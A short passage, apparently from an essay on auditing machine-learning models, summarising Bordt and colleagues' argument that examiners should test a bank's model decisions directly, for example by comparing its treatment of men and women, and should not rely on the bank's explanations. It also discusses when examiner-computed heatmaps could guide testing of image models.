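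Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats men and women. An examiner without that access cannot check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model. Their argument concerns tables of personal data, which have few enough features to test one by one. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so an examiner might still use heatmaps to decide which changes to try first, provided she computes them herself and bases her verdict on how the model responds.
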